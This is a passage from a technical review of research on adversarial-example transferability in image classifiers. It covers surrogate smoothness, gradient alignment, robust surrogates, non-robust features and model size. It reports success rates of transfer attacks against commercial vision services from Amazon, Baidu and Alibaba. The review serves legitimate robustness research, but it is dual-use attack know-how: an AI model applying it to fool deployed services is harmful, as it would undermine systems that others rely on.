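In the central experiment, Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained three networks at each of a range of budgets, which limited the length of the training perturbation. The budgets ran from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette.

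On both datasets, small training budgets increased transfer and large ones reduced it. The best training budget depended on the dataset and the size of the attack. The ImageNette surrogates showed the same pattern against three commercial services. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent.

| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
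| Amazon | 8/255 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Baidu | 8/255 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Alibaba | 8/255 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Amazon | 16/255 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 16/255 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 16/255 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The heavily trained surrogate did worse than the ordinary one on all three services with the smaller attack budget, but better on two of the three with the larger budget. This is consistent with smoothness mattering more over longer distances. The results contradict Mao and colleagues, who found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer to commercial services.

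Adversarial training smooths a network because it minimizes the highest loss within a distance r of each input, where r is the training budget. This loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest rise within that distance. If the input is at a local minimum of the ordinary loss, the gradient is zero and the largest rise is about ½λ_max r², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input. Training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling r quadruples the penalty.

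Measured curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, because the networks were already very smooth. Alignment with the targets declined gradually over the whole range. At the smallest CIFAR-10 budget, the average cosine with VGG-16 was 0.139, almost the same as the ordinary surrogate's 0.141. A small budget therefore made the surrogate much smoother with almost no loss of alignment, but larger budgets kept reducing alignment and added very little smoothness.

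### Why alignment falls

Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because the surrogate learns from unnatural images during adversarial training. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and adversarial perturbations tend to push images out of that part. A larger perturbation budget in training pushes them further out. The surrogate then learns from a different data distribution than the target did, so its gradients point in different directions from the target's.

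They tested the idea with four common ways of altering training data. Cutout hides patches of an image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. Label smoothing keeps the images unchanged but lowers the probability assigned to the correct label below 100%. The cosine with an ordinary VGG-16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup.

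These results support the general claim that a surrogate aligns less well with an ordinary target after training on altered data. They support the specific claim about adversarial training less strongly, because the three methods that did the most damage change the labels, whereas adversarial training keeps the correct ones. Label smoothing also doesn't change the images, so unnatural images cannot explain its effect.

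Alignment also depends on how the target was trained. When the VGG-16 target had been trained with Mixup, its cosine similarity was 0.160 with a Mixup surrogate and 0.038 with an ordinary one. Yet the Mixup surrogate fooled such a target only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary surrogate. Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher, which may have reduced transferability more than the better alignment increased it.

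### Separating smoothness from alignment

Regularization can smooth a surrogate without changing its training data, which helps separate the effects of smoothness and data. Zhang and colleagues compared several regularizers. One penalizes the length of the loss's input gradient, and another penalizes the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the input. They also tested SAM, the flatness method from Gubri and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, both input penalties produced much smoother networks than SAM.

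The table shows ResNet-18 surrogates attacking an ordinary VGG-16.

| Surrogate training | Average cosine with target | Transfer at 4/255 | Transfer at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Output-gradient penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and output-gradient penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

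The loss-gradient penalty left alignment at the original image almost unchanged but raised transfer by 13 points at the smaller budget and 22 at the larger, which is good evidence that smoothness itself improves transfer. Label smoothing also made the surrogates smoother, but it lowered alignment, and even a mild version cut transfer to VGG-16 from 71.4% to 44.8% at 8/255.

SAM gave a rougher but better aligned surrogate than the loss-gradient penalty did. Its attack success rate was 8.7 points higher at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but only 0.9 points higher at 8/255, perhaps partly because both rates were approaching 100%.

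Neither property is always better. In untargeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, SAM beat the two input penalties in 15 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost to them in 15 of 16 on ImageNette. This casts doubt on the advice, suggested by Demontis and colleagues' results, to choose the most strongly regularized surrogate.

Correlations across all the surrogates show the same pattern. Against a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and transfer fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Together, the two factors explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the target and budget. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and white-box success rate raised that share by at most five percentage points. These shares would probably be lower for a more varied set of surrogates,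 because all those tested on a given dataset had the same architecture and nearly all were accurate.

### Whether surrogates that generalize better transfer better

A different explanation for the benefits of regularization is that it helps the surrogate generalize, narrowing the gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones. In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Wang and Farnia trained AlexNet and Inception surrogates adversarially and narrowed this gap with early stopping and with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate halves of the training data.

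Both methods narrowed the gap and raised transfer in every tabulated comparison, across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, spectral normalization cut AlexNet's gap from 54.5 to 34.2 percentage points and raised its transfer rate to VGG-16 from 10.5% to 16.2%.

Wang and Farnia also proved a bound, but it limits the gap in an attack's transferability between training images and new ones, not the surrogate's accuracy gap. An attack that transferred equally badly on both sets of images would satisfy the bound, so the theorem doesn't show that a surrogate with a small accuracy gap transfers well.

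Zhang and colleagues dispute the general claim, and their CIFAR-10 results include counterexamples. Strong CutMix narrowed the gap from 5.6 to 4.1 points and raised test accuracy from 94.4% to 95.9%, but transfer to VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 15.7%. The loss-gradient penalty widened the gap to 7.2 points and lowered test accuracy to 92.8%, but transfer rose to 93.2%.

The result was similar with Transformers. A ViT-B/16 trained with SAM was about four points less accurate than the standard version, but it transferred better to all six targets, by 11 to 32 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM, because the standard network had extra pre-training and strong data augmentation.

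Smoothness can explain both sets of results. Zhang and colleagues argue that spectral normalization helps transfer because it makes the surrogate smoother. Wang and Farnia's own data also show that the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much transfer improves. Early stopping cut AlexNet's gap by 52 points and spectral normalization cut it by 20, but each raised the transfer rate by just under six points. A smaller gap seems to be a side effect of some methods that improve transfer rather than the cause of the improvement.

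### Two later studies of robust surrogates

Two 2025 studies appear to disagree about whether adversarially trained networks make good surrogates, but their designs differ in nearly every relevant respect.

| | *Defense That Attacks* | *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Robust surrogates in main test | Four small networks, trained with a budget of 2/255 | Three published defended models per dataset |
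| Attacks | One | Nine |
| Attack budget | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |
| Better surrogate for ordinary targets | Robust | Ordinary |
| Better surrogate for robust targets | Robust | Robust |

Both studies found that attacks on robust targets work better when the surrogate is also robust. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust targets were 13.2% accurate on adversarial images from robust surrogates and 48.1% accurate on those from ordinary surrogates. In the other study's ImageNet tests, attacks from defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended targets by an average of 3.4 to 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for attacks from ordinary surrogates.

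Results conflict on whether robust or ordinary surrogates transfer better to ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* reports a modest advantage for robust surrogates, with target accuracy of 26.6% under their attacks and 32.9% under attacks from ordinary surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports a large advantage for ordinary surrogates, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet targets by an average of 33.2 points, compared with only 5.4 to 8.2 points for defended surrogates.

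The strength of the training could explain much of this. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 2/255 allows a perturbation of length at most 3.0. That falls between the ImageNette training budget of 1, which helped transfer, and the budget of 5, which hurt transfer at 8/255. The defended ImageNet models come from a benchmark that tests resistance to perturbations of 4/255, or a length of up to 6.1, so many of them are probably past the point where more robustness helps. The conversion is rough because limiting each pixel value is not the same as limiting total length.

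An attack budget of 16/255 should also favour smooth surrogates more than 4/255 does. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can lower accuracy simply by damaging the image. If perturbations from robust surrogates disrupt an object's visible shape more than its fine texture, some of their success may come from such damage.

One attack in the larger study, LGV, shows how much the surrogate's most recent training matters. LGV retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it raised the average error of ordinary targets to 95.5%, close to the 98.4% it reached from ordinary surrogates, probably because the retraining had erased most of the robustness. With the same robust surrogate, none of the other eight attacks raised the average error above 33%.

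*Defense That Attacks* also concludes that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another, but this conclusion is less well supported than its comparison of surrogates. The paper reports accuracy under attack without adjusting for accuracy on unaltered images, and its adversarially trained convolutional networks labelled only 57% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. Ordinary mistakes therefore partly explain the low 13.2% accuracy under attack.

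The larger study found no consistent correlation between robustness and transfer, but this does not contradict the findings above, because that test included no ordinary surrogates or targets. The correlation can also be near zero if transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases.

### What follows for surrogate size

These experiments mostly varied training methods rather than network size, so any conclusion about size is an inference. If enlarging a surrogate improves its alignment with the target at the original image but also makes its loss rougher, a surrogate of intermediate size could transfer best.

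In a hypothetical attack with equal steps and a target gradient of constant length, the target's loss rises in proportion to the sum of the cosines. The small surrogate's cosine starts at 0.40 and falls by 0.02 per step. The medium one's starts at 0.55 and falls by 0.05, and the large one's starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.10.

| Number of steps | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.60** |
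| 6 | 2.10 | **2.55** | 2.10 |
| 12 | **3.48** | 3.30 | 0.60 |

The large surrogate works best for very short attacks, the medium one for longer attacks, and the small one for the longest. Here, more steps mean a larger total perturbation, not finer steps within the same budget.

The best surrogate could also change with the target, because alignment depends on both models. Zhang and colleagues found such a change when the target was trained differently. A surrogate trained with both SAM and an output-gradient penalty was the best against an ordinary VGG-16. Against a VGG-16 that had been adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, its attacks succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 70% for a surrogate with the same adversarial training as the target. If large networks align better with other large networks, replacing a small target with a large one could likewise favour a larger surrogate.

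This would fit the ImageNet results in which ResNet-18 was the better surrogate for the VGG targets and ResNet-101 was better for DenseNet-161 under the five-step attack. It would also fit Mao and colleagues' weakly supported claim that medium depth is best. But the inference depends on alignment improving with size over some range, which no experiment has shown. LeNet's poor transfer suggests that very small, inaccurate networks align badly. Among networks that have all learned the task well, a larger surrogate might be rougher without being better aligned, and the smallest would then still be the best choice.

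## Whether models of different sizes share non-robust features

Gradient alignment measures how similarly two networks respond to a small change in the input, but it does not explain why separately trained networks would be aligned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the explanation lies in the training data, because natural images contain faint patterns that predict the label. Different networks learn these patterns because they raise accuracy, so altering the patterns to fool one network also fools others. On this account, a network's size affects transfer only if it changes which patterns the network learns or how heavily it relies on them.

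### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation of every input:

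$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, and inf is the lowest value an attacker can reach. A robust feature meets the second condition for some γ above zero. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even at γ = 0.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second, x₂, is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. The scaled features are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 10x₂. Their usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, respectively, so f₂ is the better predictor even though x₂ is smaller in magnitude than x₁.

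Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. The usefulness of the first feature falls by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6, so the feature is robust. The usefulness of the second falls by 10 × 0.2 = 2, from 0.9 to −1.1, so that feature is non-robust and now points to the wrong label.

A classifier that adds the two features with weights 1 and 10 gives the input (1, 0.1) a score of 2, which is correct if the label is +1. The attack changes the input to (0.8, −0.1) and the score to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is wrong. Any other classifier with the same weights misclassifies the changed input too, even if it was trained on different examples. But a classifier that gives the second feature half the weight scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and still classifies the input correctly, so transfer depends on the weights as well as the features.

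A feature's usefulness is averaged over inputs, so a useful feature can mislead on some inputs without any attack, as x₂ does 5% of the time. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on almost nothing else:

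1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. They perturbed the image so that the ResNet-50 would assign it to the new class. The perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
4. They gave the perturbed image the new class as its label. A person would still see the original object and think the label was a mistake.
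5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. They tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs and insects. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
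| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. With random classes, the visible object doesn't predict the new label, so the network has to learn mostly from the perturbations. The next-class version is a harder test because the visible object predicts the wrong class every time. A network that relied on the object would label normal test images as the next class in the list. The CIFAR-10 network did so only 16.2% of the time and gave the correct class 43.7% of the time.

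When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, accuracy in the next-class version fell to 5.8%, and the new network chose the next class 65.5% of the time. Accuracy in the random-class version was still 25.2%, probably because some perturbations added traces of visible features. The next-class result is therefore cleaner evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

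Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-class version on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Useful non-robust features are therefore not limited to small colour photographs. The original and new networks were always WideResNets of the same size, so the experiment does not test whether networks of different sizes share these features.

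### Learning and transfer across architectures

Ilyas and colleagues linked the features to transfer by training five architectures on the next-class images from the ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned better from the relabelled images were also easier to fool, and this held for targeted attacks too.

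We would expect this if some architectures tend to learn the same non-robust features as a ResNet-50. But there are only five architectures and one surrogate, and the architectures differ in design as well as size. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways might also learn from its perturbations and be easy to fool with them.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objects that the new network may just be copying the old one, as in distillation, where one network trains on another's outputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, only its features, which is what they claim.

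Other work suggests that networks share only some of their weaknesses. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studied universal perturbations, which fool a network when added to many different images. Those built on a ResNet-18 transferred much less well than ordinary perturbations, both to a VGG-16 and to another ResNet-18. Networks therefore seem to share some non-robust features more than others.

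### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can fool a network without using features that other networks share. The attack minimizes the sum of two losses, where f is the network under attack, t the chosen wrong class, y the correct class and f₁ to f₁₀ ten other networks:

$$L(f,x,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y)$$

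The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. All eleven networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The table gives results for a budget of 8/255. Transfer was measured on a newly trained ResNet-18, and accuracy comes from the next-class experiment.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
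| Chosen class on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Chosen class on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But a ResNet-18 that had fitted 10,000 examples almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changed its prediction on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so its weakness came from fitting noise.

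Nakkiran also objects that the definition allows a feature to be any function. Every robust feature then has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on natural data but different values on perturbed inputs, so every dataset would have non-robust features. This also complicates comparisons between networks of different sizes, since two networks could have identical features on natural images and still respond differently to an attack.

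Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred to other models nor taught a new model to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the evidence that the two properties are linked. Their reply is convincing about transfer. A perturbation can exploit features of the data, quirks of one trained network, or both, and the part that exploits quirks is an overfitted perturbation in the terms of the overfitting account.

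Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common pure quirks are. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and compared the average output of four separately trained copies before and after each perturbation. A score of 1 meant the output changed as much as it does between natural images of the two classes. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

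The 2018 ImageNet comparisons used perturbations of 15/255, so few of their transfer failures may have come from perturbations that exploited only model-specific quirks. But copies of one network are easier to affect than a network with a different design, and a score slightly above 0.1 falls far short of a wrong label. The score also uses transfer to identify features, so it cannot by itself show that features cause transfer. The retraining test depends less on transfer. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on random-class examples, it reached 62.0% accuracy with examples made by ordinary PGD and 11.3% with examples made by Nakkiran's method.

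Training with SAM, which flattens the loss around a network's weights, cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But altering the network's features took a perturbation of average length 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Attacks from a smoother surrogate can therefore transfer better even though its features are equally fragile, which agrees with Gubri and colleagues' early-stopping test.

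### Whether shared data is enough

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful for anything except classifying labelled images. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features and another that kept mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each version using supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image), masked-image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise).

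To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features and divided the classifier's accuracy by that obtained with a network trained the same way on normal images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which used only supervised learning, training sets with mainly robust features gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images, and those with mainly non-robust features gave a similar 87.7%.

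Similarly, attacks transferred well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

Because every network in the test learned from CIFAR-10, the result shows that training on the same images is not enough. The networks also need a similar training objective, so a comparison of sizes should keep the objective fixed. The result does not refute the explanation of transfer between supervised classifiers, which provide most of the evidence on size.

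*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that training matters more than architecture. Adversarially trained classifiers with different designs were sensitive to similar perturbations, and simple PGD transferred between them about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer. When one or both classifiers were trained normally, the similarity was close to zero. This is some evidence against the claim that ordinary networks learn much the same non-robust features, but transfer between ordinary networks is common enough elsewhere that the measure may not detect weak similarities.

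### When one perturbation causes two different mistakes

If two networks use the same non-robust features, a perturbation that makes one misclassify an image as a cat should make the other do the same. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that this usually happened. But some examples made the second network predict a different wrong class, even when the two networks were nearly identical, and larger perturbations did not make this rarer.

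They suggest that one image can contain non-robust features of two classes, and that the networks weight these features differently. To test this, they built perturbations that pushed two networks towards different random classes at once, which worked on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained one new network on the images labelled with the first network's wrong class, and another on the images labelled with the second network's wrong class.

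In the test with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy on normal images with the first set of labels and 71.0% with the second, so the same images contained useful features of both classes. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with the first set but only 10.2% with the second. Waseda and colleagues count 10.2% as better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the difference is negligible.

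That failure is more likely to have come from a failed training run than from VGG-16 using features a ResNet-18 cannot learn, because the same combination reached 53.7% on STL-10, another set of photographs. When both attacked networks were ResNet-18s that started from the same weights, all four results were between 50% and 59%, so even networks of the same size and design can weight features differently.

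Waseda and colleagues also tested attacks that had to use features shared by several networks. They made 5,000 targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG-16, then repeated the test with a DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate. The number of attacks that produced the chosen class on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16 rose from 426 to 842, while the number that failed on ResNet-18 itself rose from 414 to 1,988. Adding the second surrogate shifted the attacks from features that only ResNet-18 relied on to features that transferred.

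### Three premises about size

Shared data can explain why transfer exists, but it does not imply any effect of size. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the inputs of two classes follow bell-shaped distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The standard classifier in this case is

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

This classifier's weights depend only on the data, so any two models that can represent it and have enough data will learn the same weights, and every attack will transfer between them. Explaining an effect of model size requires a further assumption about which features small and large networks learn.

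One possible assumption, nesting, is that large networks learn all the features that small ones learn, plus others. A competing assumption, matching, is that networks of similar size learn the same features and networks of different sizes learn different ones.

Suppose every feature has its own direction in the input, perpendicular to the others, and starts with a value of 1 in favour of the correct label. Each network adds up its features with equal weight. The surrogate uses a features, the target uses b, and they share c. A perturbation of length ε, spread evenly over the surrogate's features, lowers each one by ε/√a. The target's score falls from b to b − cε/√a, so the attack succeeds when

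$$\varepsilon > \frac{b\sqrt a}{c}$$

In the nesting example, small networks use four features, and large ones use those four plus 12 more. In the matching example, every network uses nine features, sharing all nine with networks of its own size and three with networks of the other size. The table also includes the common core, a variant of nesting in which the 12 extra features differ from one large network to another. The table shows the perturbation needed for transfer, so a lower number means easier transfer.

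| Surrogate and target | Nesting | Matching | Common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to small | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Large to small | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Small to large | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Large to large | 4 | 3 | 16 |

Under both nesting and matching, the best surrogate is the same size as the target. Under the common core, a small surrogate is better against both small and large targets, because most of the perturbation from a large surrogate goes into features that other large networks don't use. Nesting makes large targets harder to attack than small ones from a small surrogate, but not from a large one. Matching makes them easier to attack from a large surrogate, and the common core makes them harder to attack from either.

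Matching fits the 2018 measurements worst. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues found that the larger target in a family was harder to fool with every surrogate they used from outside that family, including the large ones. Nesting fits the results for those targets better. With five attack steps, replacing DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-161 as the target lowered the transfer rate by 13.4 points for the ResNet-18 surrogate but by only 3.7 for ResNet-101. The drop was also smaller for ResNet-101 in the other three comparisons, which used one step, VGG targets, or both, although in one of them the difference was less than a point.

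On handwritten digits, adversarial examples from the linear surrogate transferred to the eight-layer target far better than those from the four-layer surrogate, the opposite of what both the nesting and matching hypotheses predict. The common-core hypothesis predicts this order, but it also predicts that deeper targets are harder to fool, which was not true on digits. Perhaps digits contain few extra features for deep networks to learn, but then it is unclear why deep surrogates did so much worse.

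The best evidence for matching the surrogate's capacity to the target's comes from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, where transfer was strongest between networks of equal width. But adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, so this result may not extend to ordinary networks. Their results for ordinarily trained networks fit none of the three premises well, because adversarial examples from the wide surrogate reduced even the simple target's accuracy more than those from the simple surrogate did.

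Comparisons between model families are inconclusive. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 306 ordered pairs of ImageNet networks and found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates. Examples from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. This would fit a common core if VGG networks counted as small, but they are small only in depth, not in number of parameters. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that VGG-13 was a much worse surrogate than DenseNet-121.

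### Direct comparisons of features across widths

The most direct evidence on these premises comes from Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, who compared networks that differed only in width. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small Transformer on a text task, shrinking every layer by the same factor. They then tried to reconstruct each last-layer feature of one network from a weighted sum of another network's features. The error is the average share of variation left unexplained:

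$$\mathrm{FSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-R_j^2\big)$$

Here n is the number of features to reconstruct, and R²ⱼ is the share of feature j's variation that the weighted sum explains. An error of zero would mean that one network's features contain all of the other's. Even two wide networks with different random starting weights leave some error, so Duzgun and colleagues used that error as the baseline.

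Networks half as wide as the original reproduced its features well. Networks an eighth or a sixteenth as wide did much worse, even when Duzgun and colleagues combined enough of them to match the original's parameter count. The original network couldn't fully reproduce the features of very narrow networks either, and its error grew as they became narrower.

Strict nesting is therefore false for these networks, and the growing gap gives matching some support. However, the parts that the narrow networks failed to reproduce were essential to the wide network's accuracy, while adding the parts that the wide network failed to reproduce did not improve accuracy. Nesting may therefore be roughly true of useful features, which are the ones that matter in the account by Ilyas and colleagues.

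Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, also found that large networks learn more. A wide network's hidden layers held more information about the input than those of a narrow network with the same test accuracy. When they retrained only the last layer for a new task, the wider networks did better.

It is less clear whether the extra features differ between large networks, as the common-core explanation requires. Duzgun and colleagues cite a 2018 observation by Morcos and colleagues that wider networks learn more similar features. This counts against the common-core explanation for width and fits the better transfer from wide surrogates in Mądry and colleagues' ordinary networks. Depth, which produced the largest advantage for small surrogates, could work differently.

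All these comparisons used natural inputs and did not separate robust features from non-robust ones. Nakkiran's point about fragile twins applies here, because two networks' features can match perfectly on natural images and diverge under attack. The calculation above assumes perpendicular features, so it ignores any interference between them.

Nakkiran's method could test the premises more directly. An attacker could perturb images so that they fool a large network but ten small networks from the same family still classify them correctly, then train new networks on the relabelled images. If a new large network learned to classify normal images, the perturbations would contain useful features that the small networks lack, as nesting predicts. If it did not, the perturbations would contain only quirks of the attacked network, and the small surrogate's advantage would come down to overfitting.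 No published experiment has made this comparison across sizes.

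## Whether larger targets resist transfer because their features are more diverse

In every ImageNet comparison by Wu and colleagues, the larger of two related targets was harder to fool. One possible explanation is that a large network bases each decision on more features, so a perturbation built on another network is less likely to spoil enough of them. The argument has three premises:

1. A larger model uses more features for each decision.
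2. A perturbation from a surrogate damages only some of those features.
3. The undamaged features are enough to preserve the correct answer.

### A vote among cues

Suppose a classifier adds up several cues, each worth +1 if it points to the correct label and −1 if it points to the wrong one. A perturbation from a surrogate reverses three of them. If the classifier has five cues, its score drops from 5 to 2 − 3 = −1, so its label flips. If it has nine, its score drops from 9 to 6 − 3 = 3, so it keeps the correct label.

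The example assumes that the perturbation reverses the same number of cues in both classifiers. If it instead reverses the same share, the extra cues may not help. When each cue independently has a 40% chance of being reversed, the five-cue classifier fails 32% of the time and the nine-cue one 27%. At 60%, the failure rates are 68% and 73%, so the extra cues make failure more likely.

Correlated cues are a bigger problem. Suppose the nine cues depend on only five distinct patterns in the image, and the three patterns that the perturbation reverses supply seven of the cues. The score is then 2 − 7 = −5, and the larger classifier fails badly. More generally, if the damage to any two cues has a correlation of ρ, then n cues average out random damage only as well as this number of independent ones:

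$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, five cues are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and nine cues to 1.8, and no number of cues could be equivalent to more than two. The first premise therefore has to be about features that fail separately, and counting neurons or parameters doesn't show how many of those a model has.

### Whether extra width adds features

Duzgun and colleagues found that wide networks learn useful features that much narrower networks lack, which partly supports the first premise. But Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* that beyond a certain width, extra neurons in the last hidden layer mostly copy features the network already has.

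They kept a random subset of the neurons in that layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 were enough to label nearly every training image correctly. A linear function of those 100 could also reconstruct the activity of all 512 almost perfectly, and the small errors looked like independent noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

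The wide layer therefore holds roughly five copies of one set of features. Averaging the copies reduces noise, which may be why accuracy keeps improving with width. A perturbation that alters the underlying pattern in the image would presumably alter every copy, as in the correlated vote, but Doimo and colleagues used only natural images, so they did not test this. The copies appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay and fitted its training data completely. Doimo and colleagues varied width, whereas the ImageNet comparisons mainly varied depth.

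### Whether networks share the damaged features

The second premise requires the surrogate and target to rely on partly different features. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such differences reduce transfer. They first trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST while forcing their weights apart. Separating the weights did not affect transfer, because both networks still extracted nearly the same features in a different coordinate system. When Wiedeman and Wang compressed each network's late features to a single number, one network's number explained 99.1% of the variation in the other's.

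They then trained new pairs with a penalty of approximately −log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in one network's features that a linear function of the other's can explain. An R² of 0.99 gives a penalty of 4.6, and an R² of 0.6 gives 0.9. The penalty lowered the share explained by the compressed features from 99.1% to 60.5%.

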